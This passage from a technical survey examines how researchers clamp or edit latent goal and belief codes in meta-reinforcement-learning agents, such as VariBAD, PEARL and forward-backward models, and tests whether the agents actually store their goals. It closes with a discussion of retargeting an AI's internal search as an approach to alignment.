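The experimenter runs the agent once with reward at goal A and once with reward at goal B, until its belief about the task settles in each run. At the start of the next episode in the B run, they replace the belief with the one from the A run and hold it fixed. The weights, starting cell and history are still those of the B run, so if the agent goes to A, the belief caused the change. The reverse swap should make the agent go to B in the A run.

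Swapping the agent's belief can also disrupt its behavior regardless of which goal the new belief encodes. To check for this, the experimenter copies in a belief from a different run that found the same goal, which should leave the behavior unchanged.

If the policy has its own memory, swapping the belief and the memory separately shows which one it follows:

| Belief from | Memory from | What the result shows |
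|---|---|---|
| Run A | Run A | Should go to A; if not, the swap itself does damage |
| Run A | Run B | Going to A means the policy follows the belief; going to B means it follows the memory |
| Run B | Run A | Should give the opposite destination to the row above |
| Run B | Run B | Should go to B |

If the agent goes to A in both of the mixed rows, it may prefer A, or either source alone may be enough to send it there. If it goes to neither goal, the policy may need the two sources to agree. In that case, clamping the belief alone will not work, no matter how well the code is chosen.

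Mikulik and colleagues introduced the published method most similar to this one, which translates between a recurrent agent's internal states and exact beliefs. They measured both the translation error and whether the translated states produced the same outputs. The second measurement tests more than decoding does, because the policy has to act on the translated state.

Kuo and colleagues applied it to agents with a VariBAD-style belief, a layer of means and variances that the policy takes as input. They translated exact beliefs into that layer and measured how much return the agent lost. The loss was small, which suggests that an experimenter can write a belief into such an agent and have the policy act on it sensibly. However, the exact beliefs came from the same histories as the agent's own, so they agreed with the evidence and would have led the agent to act roughly as it would have anyway.

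### Which tests researchers have run

When the goal moves during an episode, even an unclamped agent's belief conflicts with the true goal for a while, because it still points to the old location. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a gridworld where every cell sometimes gives a reward of +1 and the goal does so most often. Ordinary inference, which assumes a fixed goal, took longer to detect the move than a method that allows for sudden changes.

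A simple calculation shows why the agent's belief lags. Suppose the goal cell gives a reward 90% of the time and other cells 10%. Each reward in a cell multiplies the odds that the goal is there rather than in any other given cell by 9, and each miss divides them by 9. After ten rewards in a row, it takes ten misses to return the odds to their starting value. During most of those ten steps the agent is nearly certain of the wrong goal, and an experimenter could score its behaviour under the old and new goals as in the conflict test. In the gridworld, Chen and colleagues compared only the agent's beliefs, not its behaviour, and moved it along the same path under both inference methods. In their locomotion tasks the policy did act on its beliefs, and VariBAD scored lower than their method, but the encoder could still update those beliefs throughout.

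The table shows how far these and earlier experiments go.

| Study | What set the latent | Conflict with the environment | Controls | Rerouting or sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Joined codes for goal and physics | None | Codes from the prior, normal inference, a policy without codes | None reported |
| Ren and colleagues | A code chosen from preferences | None; the agent received no rewards | Random questions, PEARL with ordinary rewards | None reported |
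| Kim and colleagues | Codes for terrain and robot | Yes, about the dynamics only | Wrong codes, a policy without codes | Sweep of payload and terrain codes |
| Kuo and colleagues | Exact beliefs, translated | None | Untrained agents, agents without prediction training | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues | The agent's own inference | Yes, until the belief caught up | Inference that allows for changes | None reported |

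Wu and colleagues come closest to a full test for a PEARL-style agent. Rewards cannot affect their policy while its code is fixed, so they could run the conflict test by scoring their existing recordings under other target speeds. Only the rerouting tests would need new runs.

Even less is known about VariBAD. No published study appears to have held a VariBAD-style belief at one goal while the environment supplied evidence for another. It is therefore unknown whether such an agent would walk to A and stay there through repeated penalties, though the architecture gives good reason to expect this. It is also unknown whether the agent would find its way to A from cells that it rarely visits with a settled belief, and the architecture gives much less reason to expect that.

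One of the problems that Kuo and colleagues used would be an easy first test. It has ten ordinary levers, one of which pays 5 while the rest pay 1, and an eleventh whose small payout identifies the good one. The agent gets six pulls. Suppose lever 7 is the good one and the experimenter clamps the agent's belief to lever 3. An agent that follows the clamp pulls lever 3 six times, which scores 30 under the clamped goal and 6 under the real one. An agent that ignores the clamp pulls the eleventh lever once and then lever 7 five times, which scores 5.3 under the clamped goal and 25.7 under the real one. The translation from exact beliefs to the agent's belief layer already exists, so the experimenter would only have to supply a false belief. But pulling a lever involves no route, so this test could show only that the belief controls the choice. The experimenter would still need the gridworld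 to find out whether the agent can reach a clamped goal from unfamiliar places.

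## Why a clamped agent misses the chosen goal

An agent may miss the chosen goal because the clamp is incomplete. For example, a policy with its own memory can still respond to the real rewards. An agent can also fail under a complete clamp because of the code, the way the policy uses it, or the dynamics of the environment. These failures all lower the score under the chosen goal, but they have different signs and remedies.

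### Codes outside the training range

A neural network outputs an action for any code, even one it never trained on, but that action may not be sensible. Zintgraf and colleagues expected VariBAD to have two problems with unfamiliar tasks. The encoder may produce a wrong belief, and the policy may be unable to interpret the belief without further training. Clamping removes the first problem, because the experimenter supplies the belief, but the second remains.

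The typical sign is that the agent reliably pursues goals within the training range but becomes erratic beyond it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggested detecting unfamiliar tasks by measuring the decoder's prediction error. This doesn't work under a clamp, because the decoder predicts rewards for the chosen goal while the environment gives different rewards.

Another possible check comes from PLATO, a method by Jeong and colleagues that trains several decoders on different resamples of the same data. The decoders agree closely on familiar codes and less closely on unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement was 13 times as high outside the training range as inside it for hopping robots with varying friction, and four times as high for a cheetah with varying target speeds. Across the ant's directions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.55 with how hard a task was for an ordinary agent, while distance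 in code space had almost none (−0.02). An experimenter could therefore use disagreement to screen a code before clamping it.

The main remedy is to let the policy practise on generated tasks. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, do this with TAVT, an extension of PEARL. TAVT mixes the codes of M training tasks into a new code:

z_new = α₁z₁ + … + α_M z_M, with αᵢ = β · pᵢ − (β − 1)/M

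The pᵢ are random positive weights that add up to 1, and β controls how far the mixture can go beyond the original codes. If two tasks have the codes 0 and 1, β = 1 keeps the new code between them, β = 2 lets it range from −0.5 to 1.5, and β = 3 lets it range from −1 to 2.

The policy also needs rewards for the new task. A decoder takes stored states and actions and predicts the rewards and next states under the new code. The policy trains on these predicted transitions along with real ones.

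Mixed codes are useful only if they correspond to sensible tasks. TAVT trains its encoder so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the tasks' rewards and dynamics. It also feeds the generated transitions back through the encoder and penalises any difference between the resulting code and the original. Another network learns to distinguish generated transitions from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic predictions. In task families whose dynamics vary, errors in the predicted next states made the critic overestimate returns, so TAVT blends 10% predicted with 90% real next states.

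The clearest scores come from Meta-World, where a robot arm had to reach a target or push an object to one. For the harder version of each task, the researchers divided the space of targets into 125 small boxes, trained on the central 27 and tested at the centres of the other 98. These are the success rates:

| Task | TAVT | VariBAD | RL² | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, same range as training | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
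| Reach, outer targets | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Push, same range as training | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Push, outer targets | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

TAVT lost little on the outer targets, while RL² lost a lot. But the outer targets were close to the trained region, no more than a sixth of that region's width outside it in any direction. VariBAD did better on the outer reaching targets than in the ordinary test, so they cannot have been much harder to reach.

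Most of the other tests used tasks that lay between the training tasks rather than beyond them. In one, a cheetah trained on target speeds below 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5, then had to run at five speeds in between. TAVT performed nearly as well as a version that had also trained on the test speeds. Its returns fell without generated tasks, both here and with a walker of varying mass, so the better encoder was not the only cause of the improvement. In the three task families where the researchers compared values of β, 2 worked best. With β = 3, the ant explored outside the area that contained goals.

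Training on generated tasks therefore seems to widen the range of usable codes, but the range is still narrow. In the ant task, even PLATO's score fell from 617 for directions inside the training range to 139 for directions outside it. Both methods also inferred their test codes from experience in the test task, so their scores depend on both the encoder's accuracy and the policy's ability to use the code.

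### Tasks that differ in kind

Mixing codes makes most sense when tasks differ in degree. For example, the code halfway between those for 1 m/s and 3 m/s may well stand for about 2 m/s. Even then, whether mixing works still depends on how the codes are arranged. If the codes for walking directions form a ring, as they did in T2DA, the average of the codes for north and south lies in the middle of the ring and stands for no direction.

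When tasks differ in kind, an intermediate code may not correspond to any task. For example, no obvious task lies halfway between opening a door and pressing a button. An experimenter who gradually changes one code into the other may see the robot arm switch abruptly between the two tasks, or do neither over some of the intermediate codes.

Lee, Cho and Sung studied this problem in *Parameterizing Non-Parametric Meta-Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Subtask Decomposition* (2023). They used a part of Meta-World with ten kinds of task for training and five others for testing. Each kind had 50 variants with different goals and starting positions.

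| Agent | Success on training kinds | Success on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 23.2% | 0.8% |
| VariBAD | 58.2% | 14.1% |
| LDM (VariBAD with mixed-code training) | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SDVT, five subtasks | 62.1% | 33.4% |
| SDVT, up to ten subtasks | 77.2% | 32.8% |

LDM generates tasks by mixing codes, much as TAVT does. Its lead over VariBAD on new kinds is within the uncertainty of the results.

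SDVT, the researchers' own agent, did better by describing each task as a weighted combination of subtasks. In one training run, picking up and placing an object had a weight of 0.81 on one subtask and 0.19 on another. Inserting a peg and putting a ball in a basket used the same two subtasks in different proportions. During training, SDVT also creates new combinations, and its decoder supplies their rewards. When a combination consisted of a single subtask, the agent responded to its rewards with a simple movement, such as placing an object or reaching up. New combinations of subtasks can therefore be meaningful even when the tasks differ in kind.

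However, no combination of familiar subtasks covers a task that requires a new one. Every agent had trouble placing an object on a shelf, which was absent from both training and the agent's observations. The weights also do not fully identify the task. In the same run, reaching, closing a drawer and opening a window all had their full weight on the same subtask. SDVT's policy takes a Gaussian belief as input along with the weights, so an experimenter would have to clamp both.

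### Codes that reflect how the data was collected

The encoder can also produce a familiar code that stands for the wrong task. *Meta-DT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate from stored data. The policy that collected each task's data was already heading for that task's goal, so the encoder can tell the tasks apart by the paths alone and may learn little from the rewards. If a different policy supplies the context, for example by exploring at random, the encoder infers the wrong task. This problem is called context shift.

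Context shift could defeat one of the simplest ways to find a code, which is to rewrite the rewards in a stored record and encode the result. An encoder that has learned to rely on paths will output much the same code whatever the new rewards are. Two checks would reveal this:

- Encode one path several times, with the rewards of a different goal each time. The code should change.
- Encode records that different policies collected in the same task. The code should stay roughly the same.

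*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares returns when the context comes from stored data for the test task with returns when the agent collects the context by exploring. The paper's own agent is MetaSTAR.

| Task family | Agent | Stored context | Agent's own context |
|---|---|---|---|
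| Ant, target direction | FOCAL | 194 | 115 |
| Ant, target direction | MetaSTAR | 236 | 230 |
| Cheetah, target speed | FOCAL | −36 | −57 |
| Cheetah, target speed | MetaSTAR | −33 | −60 |
| Point robot, sparse reward | FOCAL | 28 | 5 |
| Point robot, sparse reward | MetaSTAR | 42 | 21 |

MetaSTAR splits the context into two parts. States and actions depend partly on the policy that collected the data, while rewards and next states, given the state and action, depend only on the task. The code should capture the second part and as little as possible of the first. MetaSTAR therefore trains its encoder as part of a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, because the policy's habits are of little use for this prediction. The encoder in *Meta-DT* learns in a similar way.

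This nearly eliminated the loss on the ant tasks but did not reduce it on the cheetah tasks. The results are averages of only three training runs, and the comparison does not isolate context shift. An exploring agent may also fail to find the reward, especially when rewards are sparse, and its context then contains less information about the task, however good the encoder is.

The scores with stored context are more relevant to steering if the experimenter has suitable data for the chosen goal. Even if the encoder has partly learned the behavior of the policy that supplied the training data, it should give a good code when the context comes from the same kind of policy.

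### Goal and dynamics in the same dimensions

If goal and dynamics are entangled, changing the code to specify a new goal also changes the body that the policy is adapted to. Suppose an encoder has learned two dimensions that combine a robot's target speed v with its relative mass m:

z₁ = v + m  and  z₂ = v − m

A robot of mass 1 with a target speed of 1 has the code (2, 0). An experimenter notices that z₁ rises with target speed and raises z₁ to 3, hoping for a speed of 2. But the code (3, 0) stands for a target speed of 1.5 and a mass of 1.5, so the robot would run too slowly, with a gait suited to a body 50% heavier than its own. The code for a target speed of 2 and a mass of 1 is (3, 1), so the experimenter would have to change both dimensions.

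Copying a complete code avoids this mistake only if the code comes from a robot with the same body. A robot of mass 2 running at a speed of 2 has the code (4, 0), which specifies the right goal but the wrong mass. A sign of entanglement is that the robot's gait or balance gets worse when the experimenter changes only the goal. To check, the experimenter can clamp codes for the same goal from robots with different bodies. If the target speed changes from one code to the next, or the robot runs well with some and stumbles with others, the codes specify more than the goal.

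Cong, Yu and Lan (2026), in *CATAL*, try to give each factor that varies between tasks its own dimension. Separate codes for goal and physics, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, require labels that show which tasks share a goal. CATAL learns without such labels by adding three terms to the encoder's training:

- An independence penalty discourages any two dimensions from carrying related information.
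- A consistency penalty pulls the codes of two tasks together in the dimensions whose factor seems unchanged. Since there are no labels, the method treats a small difference in a dimension as noise and a large one as a real change.
- A decoder has to predict rewards and next states after the method replaces the seemingly unchanged dimensions with the average of the two tasks' codes. This encourages the remaining dimensions to contain everything that differs.

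Cong and colleagues tested CATAL on four simulated bodies. The cheetah had a target speed and the ant a target direction, while the hopper and the walker simply had to move forward fast. Mass, friction, damping and inertia could also vary. Each family had 20 training tasks and 20 test tasks. These are the average returns, with the best of four other methods in each case:

| Body | CATAL, within range | Best other | CATAL, outside range | Best other |
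|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | −150 | −197 | −184 | −212 |
| Ant | 197 | 177 | 165 | 136 |
| Hopper | 290 | 262 | 244 | 213 |
| Walker | 318 | 298 | 256 | 230 |

CATAL also did best on new combinations of familiar values, such as the mass from one training task paired with the friction from another. That test is the closest to giving a robot a new goal while its body stays the same.

It is less clear that disentanglement caused the gains. Removing all three terms lowered the cheetah's return outside the training range from −184 to −209. Removing only the independence penalty or only the averaging step lowered it further, to about −252 in one case and −239 in the other, though the results give both versions the same label, so it is unclear which is which. The terms may depend on one another. Plots of the codes show clear clusters for different masses, but Cong and colleagues did not change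 one dimension by hand to see whether only one aspect of the behaviour changed.

The theory also shows that no dimension can isolate a factor that never varies, or one that changes between every pair of tasks. The second case is common, because if designers draw speed and mass at random for each task, both will nearly always differ. CATAL puts such factors in a part of the code without the consistency penalty, where they may stay mixed. For steering, it would be better to include some training tasks that pair the same body with different goals, and others that pair different bodies with the same goal.

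### Codes that the policy ignores

Sometimes clamping the latent to different codes doesn't change the agent's behaviour. One possible cause is that the observation already reveals the task. If the gridworld displayed its goal, the policy could learn to use the display and ignore the code. Training would not correct this, because the display and the code would always indicate the same goal. The remedy is to hide the cue during training, or at least make it unreliable.

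The other common cause is posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every task. In PEARL, this can happen if β, the weight of the KL penalty (unrelated to TAVT's β), is too high. Suppose a code lowers the critic's error by 0.5 and has a penalty of 0.98 before weighting. Using this code lowers the total loss at β = 0.1 but raises it at β = 1, where the encoder may learn a vaguer code instead. If no code lowers the error by more than its weighted penalty, the encoder outputs the prior. The policy then receives random draws unrelated to the task and learns to ignore them.

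Lee and colleagues' experiments with SDVT are a partial example. One term in SDVT's training pulls the subtask weights towards an even mix. With this term at its usual strength of 0.5, the pick-and-place task had weights of 0.81 and 0.19 on two of the five subtasks. At a strength of 2, all five of its weights were between 0.18 and 0.24, and several other tasks had nearly the same mix.

Besides lowering β, designers can exempt small amounts of information from the penalty, a technique known as free bits. Qian and colleagues use it in their world model, for the codes of single observations. They replace the KL term with

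max(1, KL)

so a divergence below 1 costs no more than a divergence of zero. The code in the PEARL example, at 0.98, would incur no extra cost.

Lee and colleagues point out that a decoder can also make the latent uninformative. Agents spend most of their training in a few rewarding places, and an overfitted decoder may predict low rewards everywhere else, regardless of the latent. A cheetah that has learned its task, for example, runs at the target speed, so a decoder could often predict a high reward from steady running alone. This weakens the training signal for the encoder to put the target speed in the latent. They use LDM's remedy, dropout, which randomly blanks parts of the decoder's information about states and actions but leaves the latent intact.

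To measure how much a policy uses its code, an experimenter can hold the state fixed and vary the code. For a policy with a finite set of actions, a natural measure is

sensitivity(s) = H(average of π(· | s, z) over codes) − average of H(π(· | s, z)) over codes

where H is the entropy, a measure of randomness. This is the information that the action gives about the code in that state. Take the gridworld agent at its usual start, with one code for the top left corner and one for the bottom right. If it always goes up under the first code and right under the second, the sensitivity is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it goes up with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, and otherwise right, the sensitivity is about 0.37. A policy that ignores the code scores zero. With continuous actions, the experimenter can compare the average actions under two codes and divide the difference by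 the policy's usual random variation.

The measurement should cover many states, because two goals may call for the same action in some of them. It should also use codes from real tasks, since a policy may react strongly to a meaningless code. High sensitivity shows only that the code affects behaviour. Low sensitivity is more useful, because comparing the codes then helps to locate the fault. The encoder has collapsed if the codes for different tasks are nearly identical, whereas the policy is not using the codes if they are clearly different.

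### The right task vector in the wrong dynamics

An agent can also miss the goal when its latent code is correct. In a behavioural foundation model, this code is a task vector that specifies a reward function. Some rewards have no suitable vector, but even when one exists, the policy also needs information about how its actions will affect the environment. The ordinary forward-backward model of Bobrin and colleagues lacked this information and averaged over its training environments.

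One study of the effect used a gridworld in which the walls and doors moved between episodes. Suppose the agent stands between two doors and the goal is on the far side. The left door is open in half of the training layouts and the right door in the other half. Going through the open door leads to nine discounted visits to the goal, and walking to the closed one leads to none. A forward-backward model that cannot distinguish the layouts learns the average, which is 4.5 visits for either door. Its estimates therefore give the agent no basis for choosing the open door in any layout, including those it trained on.

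Bobrin and colleagues saw this interference in the learned vectors. When they trained a model on one layout, most task vectors they sampled led to the same action from a given state, but after training on a mixture of layouts, the vectors led to moves in different directions. In two families of mazes, the ordinary model did no better than an agent that moved at random, probably because it kept getting stuck at obstacles.

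The remedy for this problem is to give the policy a separate estimate of the dynamics, as Belief-FB and Rotation-FB do. Changing the task vector would not help, because it already describes the right goal. In a gridworld of four connected rooms, the ordinary model scored 0.15 on new layouts, Belief-FB 0.40 and Rotation-FB 0.61. In a manipulation task, the models were trained with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and tested with friction between 0.1 and 0.3. The ordinary model scored 0.20, Belief-FB 0.45 and Rotation-FB 0.55. A model given a label for each training environment fell from 0.95 to zero.

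Training on more layouts also helped Belief-FB, which improved quickly up to about 25 layouts and by less than 3% beyond that. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow range of changes in dynamics.

An experimenter can test whether the dynamics cause the miss by clamping the agent to the same task vector in an environment it handles well. If the agent reaches the chosen goal there but takes much the same path into a wall elsewhere, the vector is probably right and the agent lacks information about its surroundings.

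## Whether a working clamp shows that the agent stores its goal separately

Suppose a gridworld agent with a clamped latent goes to each chosen goal from every starting cell, stays there without reward, and walks back when the experimenter moves it away. The latent would then direct the agent to a chosen goal, but it might still not be a goal slot, a variable that the rest of the agent uses to determine what to pursue.

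The case for a goal slot rests partly on the fact that a clamp can change where the agent goes without changing its weights. When the experimenter replaces one vector, an agent that went to the top right corner goes to the bottom left instead. If a walking robot balances equally well whichever vector is used, its balance does not seem to depend on any particular goal. The natural explanation is that the agent has one set of skills and a separate variable that determines what it uses them for.

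Competent behaviour under new codes strengthens this case. When given joined codes, Wu and colleagues' cheetah did well on combinations of target speed and physics it had not seen in training. An agent that had only memorised one routine per training task would have had no routine for those combinations.

A working clamp may not show that the agent stores its goal separately, because a policy of the form π(a | s, z) only has to output a good action for each state and code. Training can produce such a policy without giving the agent any way to predict the results of its actions or compare plans. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that VariBAD needs no planning at test time, because its policy has already learned how to act on each belief. A clamp might therefore only select one of many learned mappings from states to actions.

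### A table and a planner that pass the same tests

Two gridworld agents could both take the goal's cell as their code. The first, a planner, stores a map of which move leads where. At every step it searches the map for a shortest route to the goal and makes the first move on that route. When several routes are equally short, it goes sideways first. The second agent has a table instead of a map, with one action for each of the 25 cells under each of the 21 training goals. Someone filled in the table's 525 entries by copying the planner's moves.

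The two agents always act alike on the training goals. Both score 7.3 for the top right corner from the usual start, stay there without reward, return after a push, and change destination when the experimenter swaps their codes. Starting them in unusual cells doesn't distinguish them, because the table covers every cell. Any behavioural test on these tasks checks some of the 525 entries, and all of them match. Training would rarely determine a real network's responses so completely, but in such a small grid it could come close.

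### New goals and new walls

A goal that never appeared in training can distinguish the two agents. One such goal is the cell (2, 2), next to the start, with columns and rows numbered from 1 to 5 starting at the bottom left. Given the code for that cell, the planner gets there in two moves and scores 13.9. The second agent's table has no entry for (2, 2). If the agent uses the entries for (3, 2), one of the nearest training goals, it stops one cell too far to the right and scores −1.5.

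However, an agent can pass this test without planning. Suppose a third agent follows a compass rule, moving sideways until it is level with the goal and then up or down to reach it. In an open grid it makes exactly the same moves as the planner for every goal, old or new, without a map or a search. A network could plausibly learn such a rule, which is much shorter than 525 separate entries. The compass agent arguably has a goal slot too, since it applies the same rule to whatever goal it reads. So success with new codes is evidence against a table of separate routines, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent plans.

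Walls are a better test of planning. In this test, the goal is the top right corner, (5, 5), and there is a visible wall at (5, 3), which the planner adds to its map. From (5, 2), the shortest route takes five moves and begins with a step to the left, away from the goal. The planner takes this route and scores 10.6. The other two agents keep trying to move up into the wall until the episode ends and score −1.5.

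Psychologists use a similar pair of tests on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second stimulus onwards, with one change. In the reward condition, the two rewards had changed places. In the transition condition, the third stimuli had changed places, and each kept its original reward. Finally, participants chose between the two opening stimuli, which they had not seen since the change.

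Both changes make the other opening stimulus the better choice, but they place different demands on memory. In the first condition, a learner that has stored where each opening leads only has to look up the new reward. In the second, its stored prediction is out of date. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* makes this point about agents that store how often they expect to visit each state. These agents can adapt to many changes in reward but cannot replan when transitions change, as in a detour. The paper also explores an agent that learns single transitions and recomputes the expected visits when it has to decide, which removes this limit.

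| Agent | Training goals | New goal cell | New visible wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 525 actions | Passes | Fails | Fails if the wall blocks its route |
| Compass rule | Passes | Passes | Fails if it has to move away from the goal |
| Stored predictions of future visits | Passes | Passes if a stored policy goes there | Fails until it relearns the predictions |
| Planner with a map | Passes | Passes | Passes |

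The third row matters for behavioural foundation models because they store predictions of this kind. These models are designed to pursue new reward functions, so a change in dynamics is a more revealing test. The ordinary forward-backward agents of Bobrin and colleagues failed that test, but it wasn't a fair test of planning because they had no input describing the new dynamics. Rotation-FB, which has such an input, kept some of its skill in new mazes, though a learned rule of thumb could explain that as well as planning.

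A network trained on many layouts could pass a wall test from experience, so the test layouts have to be new. For a given agent cell and goal cell, each of the other 23 cells can be open or blocked, which gives about 8.4 million layouts, some with no route to the goal. No table learned from a few thousand layouts could cover them all, so success on most new ones would mean the agent works out its moves from the layout.

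*General agents contain world models (2025)* shows that if an agent's policy performs well enough across multiple goals, an outside observer who knows those goals can recover the environment's transition function from the policy. This implies little about whether the agent plans, as the table agent illustrates. Whenever its goal is in a neighbouring cell, its action reveals which move leads there, so an observer could reconstruct most of the map from the table, even though the agent itself never uses that map.

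Evidence from inside the network can go further. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning (2025)* studies an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. Its internal features represent, square by square, the routes the agent and the boxes will take. When the researchers edited these features to favour a different route, the agent's internal plan changed within a few steps, and its behaviour changed over whole episodes. To test a clamp this way, an experimenter could look for features that shift to a new route as soon as z changes, before the agent has moved. Editing those features while z stays fixed should then change the route but not the destination.

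### A false belief or a new goal

VariBAD raises a second ambiguity. Its latent is a belief about what the environment rewards, and its policy learned to collect that reward. Clamping the belief to goal A may therefore change only where the agent expects to find reward, while it still seeks reward as before. The agent may then go to A without having A itself as its goal.

The two readings predict the same behavior if the experimenter overwrites the belief at every step and the policy has no memory. Suppose the agent reaches A and the environment gives reward only somewhere else. An agent that seeks reward would stay because it cannot register that A gives no reward, and an agent that pursues A itself would stay because it has arrived. Running the clamp for longer cannot distinguish the two readings, since the policy never receives information about the missing reward.

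To tell whether the agent seeks reward but falsely believes A is rewarded, or pursues A for its own sake, the experimenter has to let the encoder respond. The encoder works from its own memory, so the experimenter can replace that memory with one from a run in which the agent found A, then stop intervening. If the agent seeks reward, a step at A without reward should correct its belief, and it should start searching. If it pursues A for its own sake, it should register the missing reward and stay.

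Ordinary runs already favour the first prediction, because VariBAD moves on from possible goal cells once they turn out not to pay. The planted memory creates a complication, though. In training, a cell that had paid once always paid again, so no task fits a history in which A pays +1 and later −0.1. The encoder might discard A, keep it, or produce a belief that matches no cell. If the agent stays at A, the experimenter can run the decoder to see whether the false belief survived:

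| Agent's behaviour after the unpaid step | Decoder's prediction at A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | No reward | The agent seeks reward and has corrected its belief |
| Stays | Reward | The false belief survived |
| Stays | No reward | The policy favours A for some reason other than predicted reward |
| Leaves | Reward | The policy and the decoder interpret the latent differently |

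Only the third result would support the claim that the agent pursues A itself, and even then the policy might just be responding incorrectly to an unfamiliar belief.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* makes a similar comparison in language models that navigate grids. It decodes a map of the grid from a model's activations and scores each action against the best policy on that map and the best policy on the true grid. An action that is wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map suggests a mistaken belief rather than a different goal. The same scoring would suit a VariBAD agent with a free encoder, using the decoder's reward map.

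One objection to the free-encoder test is that the agent would also leave A if the latent were a goal, because the encoder would rewrite that goal after each reward. An agent whose goal always moves to wherever reward seems likely behaves just like an agent whose goal is always reward but whose beliefs about where to find it change.

Most of the disagreement comes from not specifying whether the system is the whole agent or only its policy. In the whole agent, which includes the encoder, the latent works as a belief because evidence about reward corrects it, while for the policy alone it works as a goal because the policy pursues whatever task the latent specifies. A permanent clamp cuts off the encoder and leaves only the policy, so it can produce a system that reliably pursues A without showing that the original agent had a goal anyone could change.

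### What a defined reward adds

This ambiguity is smaller in a behavioural foundation model, where z normally comes from a person's reward function and nothing corrects it while the agent acts. The code also defines a goal independently of the agent's behaviour, by assigning the reward φ(s) · z to every state. If the policy for a code earns little of that reward, it has failed at the goal the code specifies. A PEARL code doesn't define a reward in this way, so an experimenter who sees odd behaviour cannot easily tell a bad policy from an unexpected goal.

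The definition does not show how the policy uses z. Zero-shot agents have no explicit planning procedure, and Di Ventura and colleagues note that even a search through an agent's stored policies only selects among behaviours the agent already represents. But a network could run something like a search internally, as the box-pushing agent appears to, so the lack of an explicit planning procedure doesn't show how the policy uses z either.

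Behaviour alone also cannot confirm which reward function the agent is pursuing. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that different reward functions can lead to indistinguishable behaviour. In the gridworld, the best moves are the same whether the goal is worth +10 or +1.

### Did training produce the separation?

Even if one of these agents stored its goal in a fully separate slot, that would be little evidence about what training produces unaided, because the designers added the latent, chose its size, connected it to the policy and gave it its own loss. Without the decoder and its loss, VariBAD essentially becomes RL², according to Zintgraf and colleagues, and RL² has no part reserved for representing the task.

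Recurrent agents are therefore better evidence on this point, but the results are mixed. The maze agents of Li and colleagues concentrated task information in a few directions of the hidden state, while those of Kuo and colleagues formed a clean belief only with extra training in prediction.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest thing to a goal slot that nobody designed. The network had 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and other researchers had trained it to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always in the top right 5×5 area during training. In tests it could be anywhere, and the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese,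 compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with values from another maze and checked the network's preferred action where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

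Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5 often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This edit resembles a clamp, but nobody had designed the variable or trained the network to accept edits to it.

Editing the channels gave only partial control over the network. The researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean probability per step that the network would walk straight to the target. Across all targets in 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating is about 1.3% and 2.6%. Placing real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were also harder to reach, whereas a true goal slot should work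 for any target.

The network doesn't look much like a planner in its choices either. It was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for path length. A follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined a channel whose high values almost always meant "the cheese is up" in mazes like those used in training. The signal was less reliable in other mazes, as expected of a learned cue.

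In the comments on the researchers' earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a reader asked why they treated one channel as part of the network's motivation rather than as its belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that motivation has to consist of simple computations at some level, and that changing where the network registers the cheese is one way to redirect the network.

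Another experiment in the post supports the belief reading. The researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations, then subtracted that change as the network ran. The network then mostly ignored the cheese. The same subtraction worked in other mazes only if their cheese was in a similar place, which suggests that it hid the cheese at that location instead of removing a general attraction to cheese. However, the network sometimes behaved differently than it did with the cheese actually removed.

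### Retargeting a search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a much more ambitious version of this intervention. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that an advanced AI will contain internal concepts that match human ones and a general-purpose search process, which can find plans for many goals. Researchers would find the search process and the concept for the goal they want, then set that concept as the search process's input. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system learns a different goal from the intended one. People would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.

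Clamping lets researchers set the goal an agent receives, but it doesn't give the agent a search that works for any goal. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that trained systems would contain a search that one could usefully retarget. Searching is slow compared with using learned heuristics, and a system that considers only ten plans depends heavily on how it generates them. Suppose a gridworld planner considers only moves towards the top right corner and picks the best of them for its current goal. If an experimenter sets its goal to the bottom left corner, it will never get there from the centre, however well it compares the moves.

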